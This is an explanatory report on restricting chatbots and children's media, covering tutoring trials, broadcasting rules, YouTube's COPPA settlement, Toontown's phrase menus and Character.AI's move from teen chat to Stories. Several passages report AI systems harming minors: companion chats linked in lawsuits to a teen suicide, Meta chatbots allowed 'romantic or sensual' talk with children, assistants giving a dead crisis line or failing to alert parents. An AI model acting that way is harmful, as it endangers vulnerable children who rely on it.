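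*Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (Figueiredo, 2025) compared GPT-4o-mini with and without guidance. The guidance came from conversation trees that imitate the way parents help, which Figueiredo wrote after seven weeks of research with 23 children, parents and teachers in Brazil. The comparison used 1,200 exchanges with simulated children, so it can't measure learning either.

### Hints against answers

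*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, reports the trial that does measure this. It took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students from about fifty classes in grades nine to eleven took part. They had four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15 per cent of the semester's mathematics.

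One group practised with textbooks and class notes. Another used GPT Base, a ChatGPT-style interface with a simple instruction to act as a mathematics tutor. The third used GPT Tutor, which looked much the same but, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included input from teachers and gave students hints instead of the answer. Everyone then sat an exam without AI.

| Group | Practice score, compared with textbooks | Exam score, compared with textbooks |
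|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

If the textbook group had averaged 40 marks out of 100 in both practice and the exam (an invented figure), the GPT Base group would have scored 59 in practice and 33 in the exam, and the GPT Tutor group 91 and about 40. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the open version as a "crutch" and got through the practice problems without learning how to do them.

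The guided version was clearly better than the open one, with exam scores about a fifth higher, but it was no better than a textbook. A school that looked only at the practice scores would think that GPT Tutor had more than doubled what its students learned, even though the exam showed no gain.

GPT Tutor withheld answers, but it also had the teachers' input, which probably explains part of the difference. Its users got higher practice scores than users of the chatbot that gave answers, and refusing to give answers is unlikely to have produced that result by itself. The teachers' material probably made the help better as well as more limited. A provider that copied the restriction but skipped the work with teachers might get a much worse result.

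The exam could detect only one kind of harm, reduced learning, so the trial provides no evidence about the safety risks discussed in earlier sections. GPT Tutor still wrote its own replies, and the scores don't show how it would have responded to a student who mentioned self-harm, or whether any student would have grown attached to it over a year.

### Help that should fade

Withholding answers doesn't always work. Saha and colleagues describe a study of writing support in which step-by-step help made weaker students more reliant on the AI, because the long feedback took more effort to process than they could manage in the lesson. In another study, highly structured guidance limited creative exploration. Good teachers give a learner just enough help to manage a task and withdraw it as the learner improves. Several systems in the review are designed to do this, but none of the studies checked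 whether students came to rely on AI less over time.

*A Theory-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent Supporting Open-Ended STEM+C Learning* (2026) describes a more elaborate agent, CoSMoAgent, which helps students solve open-ended problems in science and computing. One part of the system processes evidence of what the students understand in the background, while another carries on the conversation and chooses among set ways of responding. The study examines how those choices changed as students mastered the task, and how probing questions could prompt students to return to discussing the problem with each other.

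It also looks closely at two pairs of students whose test scores had improved by similar amounts, to see how they differed in mastering the task and in using the agent. Like the Turkish trial, it finds that completing a task and learning from it are different things. But the study is exploratory and has no comparison group that could show whether the agent caused any learning.

### How few safeguards anyone has evaluated

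Despite their limits, these trials tested whether children ended up better off, which research on keeping children safe from AI rarely does. Saha and colleagues listed 52 safeguards and 36 risks from their 100 studies and recorded the stage each safeguard had reached. For each risk, the table gives the furthest stage reached by any safeguard against it.

| Furthest stage | Safeguards (of 52) | Risks (of 36) |
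|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 24 | 11 |
| Designed | 1 | 1 |
| Implemented | 14 | 9 |
| Evaluated | 13 | 10 |
| No safeguard | – | 5 |

Only a quarter of the safeguards had been evaluated at all. The bottom row is uncertain because, according to another part of the review, only one risk, the reuse of children's data for other purposes, had no proposed safeguard. The review's findings may be a little too bleak, because its search covered only eight computing venues, mostly conferences. It missed the journals that published Xu's and Bastani's trials, and would have missed most clinical research.

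Evaluations can also be very limited. Saha and colleagues say that existing ones often measured accuracy, the share of dangerous cases caught, or whether users finished a task, though they don't count how many were purely technical. Such results may not carry over to real use. For example, classifiers trained to spot sexual risk in conversations with adults who posed as minors did poorly on young people's real private messages on Instagram. Lessons about privacy improved what children knew and the precautions they reported taking, but no one established that the children were less exposed to harm afterwards.

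Xu's trials reported both kinds of result. The 0.88 agreement measures how well the software sorted answers, and the comprehension scores measure how well the children understood. For the bedtime dialogue, the equivalents would be the share of worrying messages that the safety check caught and the share of children in danger who reached an adult, which is much harder to find out.

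## What did earlier limits on children's media achieve?

Regulators and media companies restricted what children could watch and say long before chatbots. Some of their rules have been in force for decades, far longer than any trial described so far, and broadcasting has the longest record. In 2020 YouTube switched off comments, personalised adverts and other features on videos made for children, which gave economists an unusually clear comparison of before and after. The earlier restriction most like a narrow mode was in online games that let children talk to each other only by picking phrases from a menu.

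### The nine o'clock watershed

British television channels should generally not show material unsuitable for children between 5.30am and 9pm. The 9pm watershed goes back to the Television Act of 1964. According to *TV watershed has been protecting viewers for 50 years* (2014), published by the current regulator, Ofcom, the act required the regulator of commercial television to draw up a code on violent scenes, particularly for hours when many children would be watching. Ofcom's *Section one* (2021), the part of its code that protects under-18s, says that the change to adult material at the watershed must not be "unduly abrupt".

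Ofcom enforces the rule after programmes are broadcast. In the decade to 2014 it found more than 350 programmes in breach, and its fines ranged from £10,000 for a music video with drug-taking and nudity to £60,000 for adult chat adverts. More recently, Ofcom (2024) objected to Channel 5 +1's showing of the thriller *Primal Fear*, which began at 4.05 a.m., because it included very strong language after the protected hours had begun.

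Most of the published figures measure whether people know about the watershed, not whether it protects children. In Ofcom's *Cross Platform Media Tracker 2024*, 87 per cent of adult viewers knew that such a rule existed. Only 55 per cent of parents with a child under 16 at home knew that it started at 9pm, compared with 74 per cent of other adults. Most of the parents who got it wrong thought it started earlier, so they erred on the side of caution. But in research that Ofcom (2018) cites, 46 per cent of 11- to 15-year-olds said they watched post-watershed programmes alone. The rule has applied to the whole country for 60 years, so no comparison group could show what children would have seen without it.

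Since 2019, channels have been able to show adult programmes in the daytime if viewers must enter a PIN. Among parents of 11- to 15-year-olds, 85 per cent were confident that the PINs they had set up gave adequate protection, yet 40 per cent of children that age knew their parents' PIN. On-demand services often just ask viewers how old they are. Of the 12- to 15-year-olds who had been asked this, 61 per cent had ticked a box to say they were older than they were. Children would probably do much the same with a chatbot that assigns modes by self-declared age.

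Viewers in a study summarised by the European Audiovisual Observatory still valued the watershed, but it has become less effective as a parental control because on-demand services have no schedule. For these services, Ofcom now relies on age ratings, warnings, parental controls and age assurance. In *Audience protection measures in practice* (2025), Ofcom judged the services' use of these measures broadly adequate.

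The watershed is easy to enforce because a channel sends everyone the same programme at the same time. Staff can watch it beforehand, and any viewer can report a breach, which Ofcom can check against a recording. The comparison works fairly well for a chatbot that sends only replies people wrote in advance, but poorly for generated text, which one child reads once, usually alone.

### How *The Jetsons* became educational

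The US Children's Television Act of 1990 tried to make stations supply good children's programmes, whereas the watershed keeps programmes away from children. The Act limited advertising in children's programmes and required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American stations, to consider at each licence renewal how well the station had served children's educational needs. Education Week (1992) reported that the FCC declined to set a minimum number of hours of educational programming.

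Some stations complied by relabelling existing programmes. *Time* found stations describing *The Flintstones*, *The Jetsons* and *G.I. Joe* as educational. The media watchdog FAIR recalls a Tennessee station's claim that *The Jetsons* "instructs children about the world in the year 2000". *Broadcasters' License Renewal Claims Regarding Children's Educational Programming* (Kunkel and Canepa, 1994) examined 48 stations that sought licence renewal in 1992. The stations reported an average of about three and a half hours a week of programmes designed to educate children, but many were of questionable educational value.

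The FCC's *Broadcast Services; Children's Television* (1996), the order that tightened the rules, explains why stations were reluctant to show educational programmes for children. Stations earn their money from advertising, and advertisers pay for large audiences with money to spend. Children's programmes draw small audiences, and educational ones can draw even fewer viewers because a lesson for four-year-olds bores a ten-year-old. A station that showed many educational programmes would lose money to a rival that showed few.

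The order defined a "core" educational programme as one that had education as a significant purpose, lasted at least 30 minutes, aired every week between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., and carried an on-air label. Stations had to show three hours of these a week. They had already been claiming more than that on average, so many of them had to change little, and the definition mattered more than the quota. Length and time slot are easy to check, but "significant purpose" is a matter of opinion, and stations continued to exploit that. FAIR cites a 1999 study by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which a fifth of the programmes presented as educational had little or no educational value.

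A later assessment co-led by Barbara Wilson of the University of Illinois, described in *Quality, quantity lacking in children's educational TV, study says* (2008), rated 13 per cent of the labelled programmes highly educational and 23 per cent minimally so. According to Youth Today, the highly educational share had fallen by more than half in a decade. The study also found that 59 per cent of stations aired only the minimum three hours, which is probably the best evidence that the quota had some effect. So many stations are unlikely to have settled on the same amount by chance, and some would presumably have shown less without the rule. The quota seems to have kept more educational programmes on air but done little to improve them.

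Refusing to renew a station's licence was too severe a penalty to be credible. FAIR reports that by about 2002 the FCC had never done this to a station for failing the educational requirement. Fines were more realistic, and in 2007 the broadcaster Univision agreed to pay $24 million over telenovelas it had counted as educational. According to Broadcast Law Blog (2015), the FCC later renewed some challenged licences but warned other stations that it would want "credible evidence" if anyone questioned a programme's purpose. By then children had plenty to watch elsewhere. Shields (2019) describes FCC plans to let stations start children's programmes at 6 a.m. and move some of them to secondary channels. The commission approved a version of those changes in July 2019.

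A law that required chatbot companies to offer children a "guided" or "educational" mode would invite the same relabelling. A company could add a cartoon mascot to its open-ended chatbot and call it a tutor. Rules are harder to dodge if they depend on features an outsider can check, such as whether the user can type freely or whether a person approved every reply.

### When the character sells

The act limited advertising to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays, which a regulator can check by timing the adverts. A related FCC policy, dating from the 1970s, bans *host selling*. A character from a children's programme may not appear in adverts during that programme or right next to it, because young children trust the character and may not notice that an advert has started.

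The ban has a large gap because it allows a programme to be an advert itself. A station could legally show *G.I. Joe*, which Time called a "weekly cartoon plug for war toys", as long as it ran no adverts for those toys in the breaks.

The rule against host selling, in which a character from a children's show advertises products during or next to that show, may be the part of broadcasting law that applies best to chatbots. A companion character that suggests a paid upgrade is doing much the same thing, but unlike a cartoon character, it can do so right after a child has confided in it.

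### YouTube switches features off

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires online services aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information. Since 2013, personal information has included identifiers that let a company recognise a user across websites. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and New York's attorney general accused YouTube of using such identifiers to aim adverts at viewers of children's channels, and in September 2019 Google and YouTube settled the case for $170 million. According to the complaint, YouTube told one advertising company that it had no users under 13, but told Mattel that it was "today's leader in reaching children age 6-11".

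Since January 2020, YouTube has required creators to say whether each channel or video is "made for kids". It uses a classifier to look for mislabelled videos. On children's videos, it switched off personalised adverts, comments, live chat, notifications and saving to playlists, among other things.

The restrictions depend on the video rather than the viewer's age. YouTube says it treats data from anyone who watches children's content as a child's data. This spares the company from checking ages, but it means a grandfather can't comment on a nursery rhyme video while a nine-year-old can comment on a general-audience video about sports cars. YouTube's *Watching "made for kids" content* also warns that the company does not automatically consider videos with the "made for kids" label appropriate for children.

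Creators had a reason to avoid the "made for kids" label, because it cost them advertising revenue. The FTC warned them of penalties of up to $42,530 per mislabelled video. Its best-known case against a creator was against Disney in 2025. Disney had labelled whole channels instead of checking each video, and the FTC alleged that children watching the mislabelled videos got targeted adverts, open comments and autoplay to videos not made for them. More than 300 Disney videos had their labels changed to "made for kids", according to a law firm's account (Willkie, 2025). Disney agreed to pay $10 million and to review its videos until YouTube introduces age assurance that could make the labels unnecessary.

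Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the YouTube settlement because they thought it too weak. EPIC's *FTC YouTube Settlement Fails to Safeguard Children's Privacy* (2019) reports that one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, wanted a "technological backstop" so that protection wouldn't depend on creators' labels. A third commissioner, Noah Phillips, worried that children would get fewer and worse videos.

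### Fewer videos, and fewer original ones

*COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested Phillips's prediction by following 5,066 of the most popular American channels from July 2018 to December 2020. Before the settlement, 697 of these channels had made only children's videos, 597 had made some and 3,772 had made none.

Simply comparing children's channels before and after January 2020 would confuse the settlement with everything else that happened that year, including a pandemic. The team used a *difference-in-differences* design, which takes the change in children's channels and subtracts the change in the channels that the settlement didn't cover:

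effect = (after − before, children's channels) − (after − before, other channels)

If children's channels went from ten videos a month to nine while the others went from ten to eleven (invented figures), the estimated effect is a drop of two videos a month, the difference between the two changes. The full model also adjusts for each channel's usual output and for anything that affected all channels in a given week. It treats the four months between the announcement and the change separately, in case creators adjusted early.

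The table shows changes relative to channels that made no children's videos, except in the last row, which gives the share of channels that released nothing in 2020.

| | Children's channels | Mixed channels |
|---|---|---|
| Videos released | 18% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Views | 20% fewer | 13% fewer |
| New subscriptions | 25% fewer | 24% fewer |
| Released nothing in 2020 | 17.5% | 4.9% |

Of the channels that made no children's videos, 5.1 per cent released nothing in 2020. For mixed channels, giving up children's videos was easier than closing, and 36 per cent of them stopped making any.

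The remaining videos got worse on the measures available. In the published version of *COPPAcalypse?*, the share of original content fell by 9 per cent, as channels reused more old material in compilations. Combined with the 18 per cent fall in output, this implies that children's channels made about a quarter less original material (0.82 × 0.91 ≈ 0.75). Captions written by a person, which help deaf children and children learning to read, fell by 28 per cent. Viewers' ratings also fell by 9 per cent, but this may partly mean that YouTube had become worse at showing people videos they would like.

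Lower advertising revenue is the obvious explanation. One creator who shared data with the team saw advertising prices fall by 73 per cent. The FCC had also said in 1996 that children's programmes earn too little to attract much investment. The American quota tried to make broadcasters supply them anyway, while the YouTube settlement reduced what creators earned from children's content without requiring them to keep making it.

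The estimates have weaknesses. Advertisers may have moved their money to general-audience channels, which would make the gap between those channels and children's channels larger than the damage to children's channels. Johnson and colleagues also ran a check that left out general-audience channels and used children's and mixed channels from the previous year for comparison. They drew their sample from channels that were still popular in June 2021, so it missed some of those that lost the most, which would make the true loss larger. They can't separate the effect of losing personalised adverts from that of losing the other features, although creators worried most about the adverts. Closing comments may also have harmed most children's videos less than it seems, because YouTube had already disabled comments on many of them in 2019 to keep out predators.

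Johnson and colleagues cite two other studies. Kircher and Foerderer found a similar drop in children's content on 1,676 educational channels in several English-speaking countries. In the other study, developers of children's apps invested less after a ban on targeted advertising.

These studies show that a restriction meant to make children's media safer can also leave children with less of it. They don't show that the settlement was a mistake, because they didn't measure what children gained from less tracking or whether having fewer compilations of old cartoons harmed anyone. YouTube also seems to have switched off more than COPPA required, since the law allowed some personalisation that didn't involve building a profile of the child. A company that risks a large penalty for each mistake has good reason to remove anything doubtful, and a chatbot company may do the same.

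YouTube also runs a separate service, YouTube Kids, that is much closer to a narrow mode. Launched in 2015, it offers selected videos without personalised adverts. In a British survey that Johnson and colleagues cite, 39 per cent of children aged five to seven used only YouTube Kids. Among Americans aged eight to twelve, 23 per cent had ever used it and 7 per cent used it most. Older children could also use the open version, and mostly chose it.

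### Chat without typing

In *The Untold History of Toontown's SpeedChat* (Habitat Chronicles, 2007), Randy Farmer, who had helped build some of the first online worlds, writes that Disney was considering a game based on its film *Hercules* in 1996. Disney's standard was that no child would be harassed, "even if they don't know they are being harassed". Farmer's team replied that this ruled out chat, because filters didn't work and enough human moderators would cost too much.

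Someone from Disney suggested letting children build sentences from a list of safe words. The project's manager had tried that at another company, using only basic grammar and harmless nouns such as cars and animals. Within minutes, the first 14-year-old boy to test it used the approved words to write something obscene about a giraffe and a bunny. A chatbot template carries the same risk if its builders check the fillers but not the combinations.

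Disney's later projects offered whole sentences instead. *Toontown*, an online game for children and families that launched in 2003, called its version SpeedChat. A player opened a menu, chose a subject and picked a sentence. The game tailored some sentences to the player, so that "I need to find" came with the items that player was looking for. The rudest sentence available was "You stink!" Mike Goslin, who led the development, argues in *Postmortem* (2004) that a finite set of sentences made it "impossible to communicate any personal information".

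Two friends who wanted to type freely to each other could swap a secret code outside the game, for example on the playground, and enter it. A child would then type freely only with someone they already knew, as long as nobody could pass a code inside the game.

*Toontown* then gave players houses and furniture. Farmer describes how one player would invite another home and arrange the furniture into the shape of a number or letter. The visitor wrote it down, picked "Okay" from the menu and waited for the next one. Once they had the whole code, the two strangers could type whatever they liked. Farmer had warned Disney in 1996 that children who could move objects could spell with them, after the designers of the *Hercules* game mentioned blocks that players could push around.

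Goslin's claim was true of any single sentence, but players could send as many sentences as they liked. A menu of *M* phrases allows M^k different sequences of *k* messages, so 100 phrases allow 100^5 = 10^10 sequences of five messages, as many as there are ten-digit phone numbers. Two players who had agreed on a pair of digits for each phrase could send any phone number in five messages. The hard part for strangers is agreeing on the code, which may be why they used furniture instead, since a 4 made of chairs can be read without one.

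Neither designer reports how many players did this, or whether anyone came to harm. Farmer's example ends with a player who claims to be 15 asking for the other player's age, sex and location. That player could have been a bored teenager or an adult pretending to be one, and the game had no way to check. Farmer concludes that customers "will always find a way to connect with each other".

### Why typing came back

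With menus, *Toontown* needed no support staff inside the game, which Goslin lists among the reasons it was cheap to run. His experience with filters was much worse. The team kept adding to a long list of words banned from character names until it gave up and had a person read every name players submitted. It also built a name generator, with results such as "Dippy Funnycorn", so that younger players didn't have to think of a name.

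Even so, children's games moved towards typing. Club Penguin, an online world of cartoon penguins that Disney bought in 2007, let parents choose between Ultimate Safe Chat, which limited children to a menu of phrases, and a standard mode with filtered typing. Roblox, a platform where users build and play games, used to restrict younger players to preset phrases but later replaced these with filtered typing. *Toontown* also added a mode in which players could type words from an approved list.

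The designers' accounts suggest why. Goslin wrote that a children's game has to be safe "without smothering your community". Players who will spend half an evening moving chairs to pass on one code clearly want to say more than a menu allows. Farmer doubted that an earlier Disney world with preset sentences had ever been very popular. A filter is less safe than a menu, but a company can improve it gradually, whereas a menu that covered everything a ten-year-old might want to say would be too long to use.

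### Where the comparison fails

Television can't respond to a frightened child, and children don't expect it to, so broadcasting rules deal almost entirely with what children see, when they see it and what is advertised to them. A chatbot can also expose a child to something harmful, but it can fail a child who asks for help, as Woebot did in the BBC's test, and watersheds and quotas were not meant to prevent that. The FCC could also, at least in theory, threaten a station's licence, whereas American chatbot companies need no licence and have stronger free-speech objections to regulation than broadcasters do.

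The SpeedChat menus in *Toontown*, which looked like a chatbot's buttons, controlled what people said to each other, and the danger was that a stranger might work hard to get round the limits. A code only works if both sides understand it, and a fixed-menu chatbot can't learn one or offer to meet anywhere else. Fixed menus should therefore be harder to defeat in a chatbot than they were in *Toontown*. *Toontown* doesn't show how well buttons that prompt a language model would work, however, because every sentence in SpeedChat was fixed.

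Children in *Toontown* also had something to do besides talk. They threw pies at robots, and the chat menu only had to help them do that together. A companion chatbot has little to offer if users can't type, which is presumably why Character.AI offered teenagers interactive stories when it ended their open-ended chats.

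## Which chatbots and toys have been narrowed for minors?

Character.AI now gives teenagers stories in place of chats. Most other companies still let minors chat but have changed what the model will discuss or which characters it will play.

| Product | For whom | What the company changed | Can the user still converse freely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI (November 2025) | Under-18s | Ended open-ended chat and added Stories | No |
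| Meta's AI characters (January 2026) | Teenagers | Paused access to the characters | Only with Meta's general assistant |
| ChatGPT for Teens (August 2026) | Teenagers | Stricter content rules, alerts to parents | Yes |
| Google's Gemini (2025) | Under-13s and teenagers | Stricter filters, a parental off switch for under-13s | Yes |
| Generative toys | Young children | Filters and a childlike character | Yes, by speech |

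### Character.AI tried filters first

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021, after working on a conversational language model that Google had decided not to release. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) quotes a 2023 interview in which Shazeer said that large companies had "concerns around launching products that can say anything". Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. Users could invent a character, talk to it for as long as they liked and publish it for others. The minimum age was 13 in the United States and 16 in Europe.

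In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Axios' *Chatbot companions pose dangers to teens* (2024) reports that the two Texas families filed their lawsuit, which quoted the "reasonable response" message, that December. Parents in Colorado and other states sued later.

Character.AI responded by keeping open-ended chat for minors but adding filters and other protections. It moved minors to a different AI model and restricted their characters and types of conversation, according to Metz in *No oversharing Character.AI bans teens out of chatrooms as lawsuits pile up*. Parents could get a summary of their child's activity, but not the chats themselves. Certain phrases about suicide or self-harm brought up a crisis line.

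In August 2025, Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told *Wired* that his six-year-old daughter loved the app and that its disclaimers would keep users from mistaking a character for a real companion. Harrison Dupré, in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors*, contrasts that interview with the company's announcement two months later.

### From two hours a day to none

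On 29 October 2025, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. It would first limit minors to two hours a day, then lower the limit in stages to zero, Anand explained in a TechCrunch interview republished in BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. To identify minors, the company built a model that estimates age partly from the characters a user chooses. Adults mistaken for minors could prove their age through an outside company.

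Character.AI said it had received questions about the content teenagers might encounter and about how open-ended chat "might affect teens, even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens*, 2025). Dependence is the obvious example of a harm that even perfect content controls would not prevent.

Character.AI gave a sensible reason for caution, but it shouldn't be cited as a finding, because the company offered no evidence that chat has such effects. Harrison Dupré notes that the announcement cited no internal safety research and didn't mention the lawsuits. Anand told Metz that nobody knew what long-term, open-ended chats do: "We don't know whether they're good or bad." The company was also under a lot of pressure. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating it along with six other companies, California had just passed a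 law on companion chatbots, and the day before the announcement, two senators had proposed banning such companions for minors.

Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors on 25 November but let them stay on the platform. According to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, they would keep access to parts of it, including their old chats and the tools for making characters, videos and streams. But Karandeep Anand, Character.AI's chief executive, acknowledged that users spent a much smaller share of their time on these features than on chat.

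### What Stories restricts

Character.AI launched Stories the same day and called it "a guided way to create and explore fiction, in lieu of open-ended chat" (*Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*). Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* describes how it works.

| Stage | What the teenager can enter | What the system supplies |
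|---|---|---|
| Cast | Two or three characters from the platform | Nothing new |
| Genre | A choice | Nothing new |
| Premise | Their own text, or a request for a premise | A generated premise, if requested |
| Each branch | A decision about what happens next | The next part of an AI-guided narrative, with pictures |

In Character.ai's Stories, a teenager might choose a vampire and a detective, pick horror as the genre and write that the two are trapped in a school overnight. The story begins, then pauses so the teenager can decide whether the characters search the cellar or hide. The teenager can replay it with different decisions and, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*, share the endings with friends.

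Stories limits user input almost as much as a menu does, except that users can write the premise. Its output is much closer to open chat because AI produces the narrative. Stories is therefore bounded generation, very different from the 25-scene story that a reviewer could read in under half an hour.

Suppose, to invent some small figures, that the platform offered only 100 characters and ten genres. A user could choose two characters in 4,950 ways or three in 161,700, and with ten genres that makes

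(4,950 + 161,700) × 10 = 1,666,500 starting points

before anyone has written a premise or made a decision. Character.AI lets users create characters of their own, so the real number is far higher. The company can't read every story first, so Stories lacks the main advantage of a fixed menu.

Stories does remove the exchange in which a character answers whatever the user has just said. A teenager can no longer tell a character about a bad day and get sympathy, advice or encouragement to do something dangerous. The premise still gives users a small opening to write about themselves. A girl could write that the heroine is 14, hates school and has decided not to be there on Monday, and the model would have to work out whether this was fiction. A character couldn't then ask her about it over several messages, so neither a harmful nor a helpful conversation could follow.

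The effect on attachment is harder to guess. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025) reports that the company promised Stories won't reuse sensitive content from old chats, so a character shouldn't bring up what a teenager once confided. But the company also presented Stories as a way for teenagers to continue with "their favorite Characters". A lonely teenager could replay stories about the same character every evening, although each story ends, unlike the old chats.

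### What critics found after the launch

ParentsTogether, an advocacy group for families, writes in *Character AI just became the first major AI chatbot platform* that some Stories use cartoon characters to act out disturbing or inappropriate scenarios. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the company on 8 January 2026, alleging that Stories lets minors set up scenes between AI characters that depict "explicit and romantic relationships and violence".

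Neither critic says how many stories they examined or how many were unsuitable. ParentsTogether had campaigned against the platform, and a legal complaint gives only one side. But both accounts are consistent with the design, since a branching menu stops a user from chatting to a character but doesn't stop the model from writing a violent scene. No systematic test of Stories seems to have been published, although one would be easy to run. Researchers could register as 14-year-olds, start a few hundred stories from ordinary and risky premises, and have paediatricians rate the results.

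Both critics also said that a minor could get back to open chat by creating a new account with a false birth date. Stories doesn't protect minors who do this.

In another criticism, Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Nolan that the changes left in place the design features that encourage emotional dependence, "not just for children, but also for people over 18". Adults in acute distress could still use open-ended chat, and teenagers would presumably regain access when they turned 18.

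### Did narrowing ruin the company?

Character.AI settled several of the families' lawsuits early in 2026. On 12 October it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the American procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The accounts don't support treating the bankruptcy as a warning to other companies, even though it came within a year of Character.AI removing its main product for teenagers.

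Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company told the court its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. Colin Adams, who had succeeded Anand as chief executive, wrote that "at all times, Character has struggled with profitability". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives more of the figures that Koebler found in Adams's declaration:

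| | Millions of dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Spending on computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Spending on computing, 2025 | 10 |
| Spending on computing, January to August 2026 | About 7 |
| Highest revenue from all sources | 5.3 |
| Loss, August 2026 | About 8 to 9 |

The company's best month of revenue would have paid for about half of its average monthly computing costs in 2025, before salaries. It already had a shortfall in 2024, when teenagers could still chat without the two-hour limit.

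Minors also appeared to be a small part of the business. Under 10 per cent of the company's roughly 20 million users had declared themselves under 18. If they had brought in 10 per cent of revenue in the best month, losing all of them would have cost about $530,000 a month. If they had brought in a third, the cost would have been $1.8 million, still far below the company's monthly loss. Minors also used computing power, and a company that spends more on computing than it earns may lose less money when some of its users leave.

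The figure of under 10 per cent for minors is uncertain because teenagers lie about their age, and Anand told The Verge that the company couldn't know the real numbers until it began using its age model. Anand also said that earlier restrictions in 2025 had already reduced the number of minors, so the figure leaves out those who had gone. Investors may have valued a young audience for its future spending. The company also introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, and switched to cheaper models, so the effect of ending teenagers' chats can't be separated from the effects of these changes.

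The company said legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, and those costs came largely from what had allegedly happened in open chats. So the case is at least as much a warning about the open mode as about the narrow one. It also can't show that a narrow mode pays for itself, because Character.AI doesn't appear to have published how many teenagers used Stories or what they spent.

### The sale leaves the teenagers' accounts behind

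After the bankruptcy, a newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered $10 million in November for the app and its user data, including chat histories, and 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale. They claimed that the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). That is again about a tenth, though both figures may depend on the ages users gave.

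Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai auction with a bid that rose to more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to use some of the technology. A year earlier, Disney had demanded that Character.ai remove its characters, complaining that some chatbots were sexually exploitive and dangerous to children. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

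The sale still needs court approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December 2026. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adults will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but no under-18 account or its data will pass to the buyer. That protects what teenagers had confided, but if the sale closes on these terms, the buyer will take over Stories without its existing teenage users and may see little reason to keep developing it.

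### Meta removes the characters but keeps the assistant

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, restricted minors' access to AI characters in several steps. In spring 2025, 404 Media's *Instagram is blocking minors from accessing chatbot platform AI Studio* reported that AI Studio, where users make and find characters, showed an error message to accounts registered to under-18s but still opened for adult accounts. That August, Reuters reported that internal guidelines had allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them.

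In October 2025, Meta announced controls that would let parents block all AI characters or particular ones, and see summaries of the topics their teenagers discussed. Unless parents acted, teenagers would have kept access to the characters. In January 2026, before those controls were fully available, Meta paused teenagers' access to its characters worldwide. Diallo (2026), in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, reports that Meta was working on a version for teenagers that would stick to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies.

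With Stories, Character.AI ended the conversation but let the model write about almost anything that fits a story, while Meta planned to keep the conversation and limit its subjects. A subject limit should reduce sexual or violent content if the scope classifier works. It would do much less to reduce dependence, because a 14-year-old can grow attached to a character that talks only about football, particularly one that remembers every match they have discussed.

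The pause covered characters, but teenagers could still use Meta AI, the company's general assistant. That assistant gave KORA's simulated teenager with anorexia the number of a disconnected crisis line. Removing characters probably removes the riskiest part of the service, since companions did much worse than general assistants in Brewster's tests, but it doesn't make the assistant safe. No one seems to have published an independent test of the planned teenage characters.

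### ChatGPT and Gemini keep the conversation open

Unlike Character.AI, OpenAI kept open-ended chat for teenagers. In September 2025 it let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT would be unavailable and switch off features such as memory. Teenagers with linked accounts also got less graphic content and less romantic or violent roleplay. ChatGPT for Teens, announced in August 2026, also lets teenagers raise any subject, and the model writes every reply under stricter rules than for adults.

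In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests after the launch, the rule against explicit sexual roleplay held, perhaps because such roleplay is fairly easy to recognise in a single message, but the alerts to parents never arrived. The tests don't show whether the system failed to recognise the danger or failed to get a message to an adult. OpenAI has had little chance to test Character.AI's worry about perfect content controls, because OpenAI's own controls are still far from perfect.

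Google offers its Gemini chatbot to teenagers with extra filters. In 2025 it began opening Gemini to under-13s whose parents manage their accounts through Family Link, its parental control service. Parents can switch Gemini off, but a child who has it can type any question. In September 2025 Common Sense Media rated both the under-13 and teenage versions "high risk". It found that both were essentially the adult product with added safety features, and could still give unsafe advice about mental health or share unsuitable material about sex and drugs. It also credited Gemini with telling children clearly that it was a computer and not a friend.

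That rating predates Gemini's current models, and Common Sense Media campaigns for tighter limits. Google also did not stop AI Mode, the chatbot in its search engine, from doing children's homework. A tutor that gives only hints would have been narrower and, judging by the Turkish trial, better for learning.

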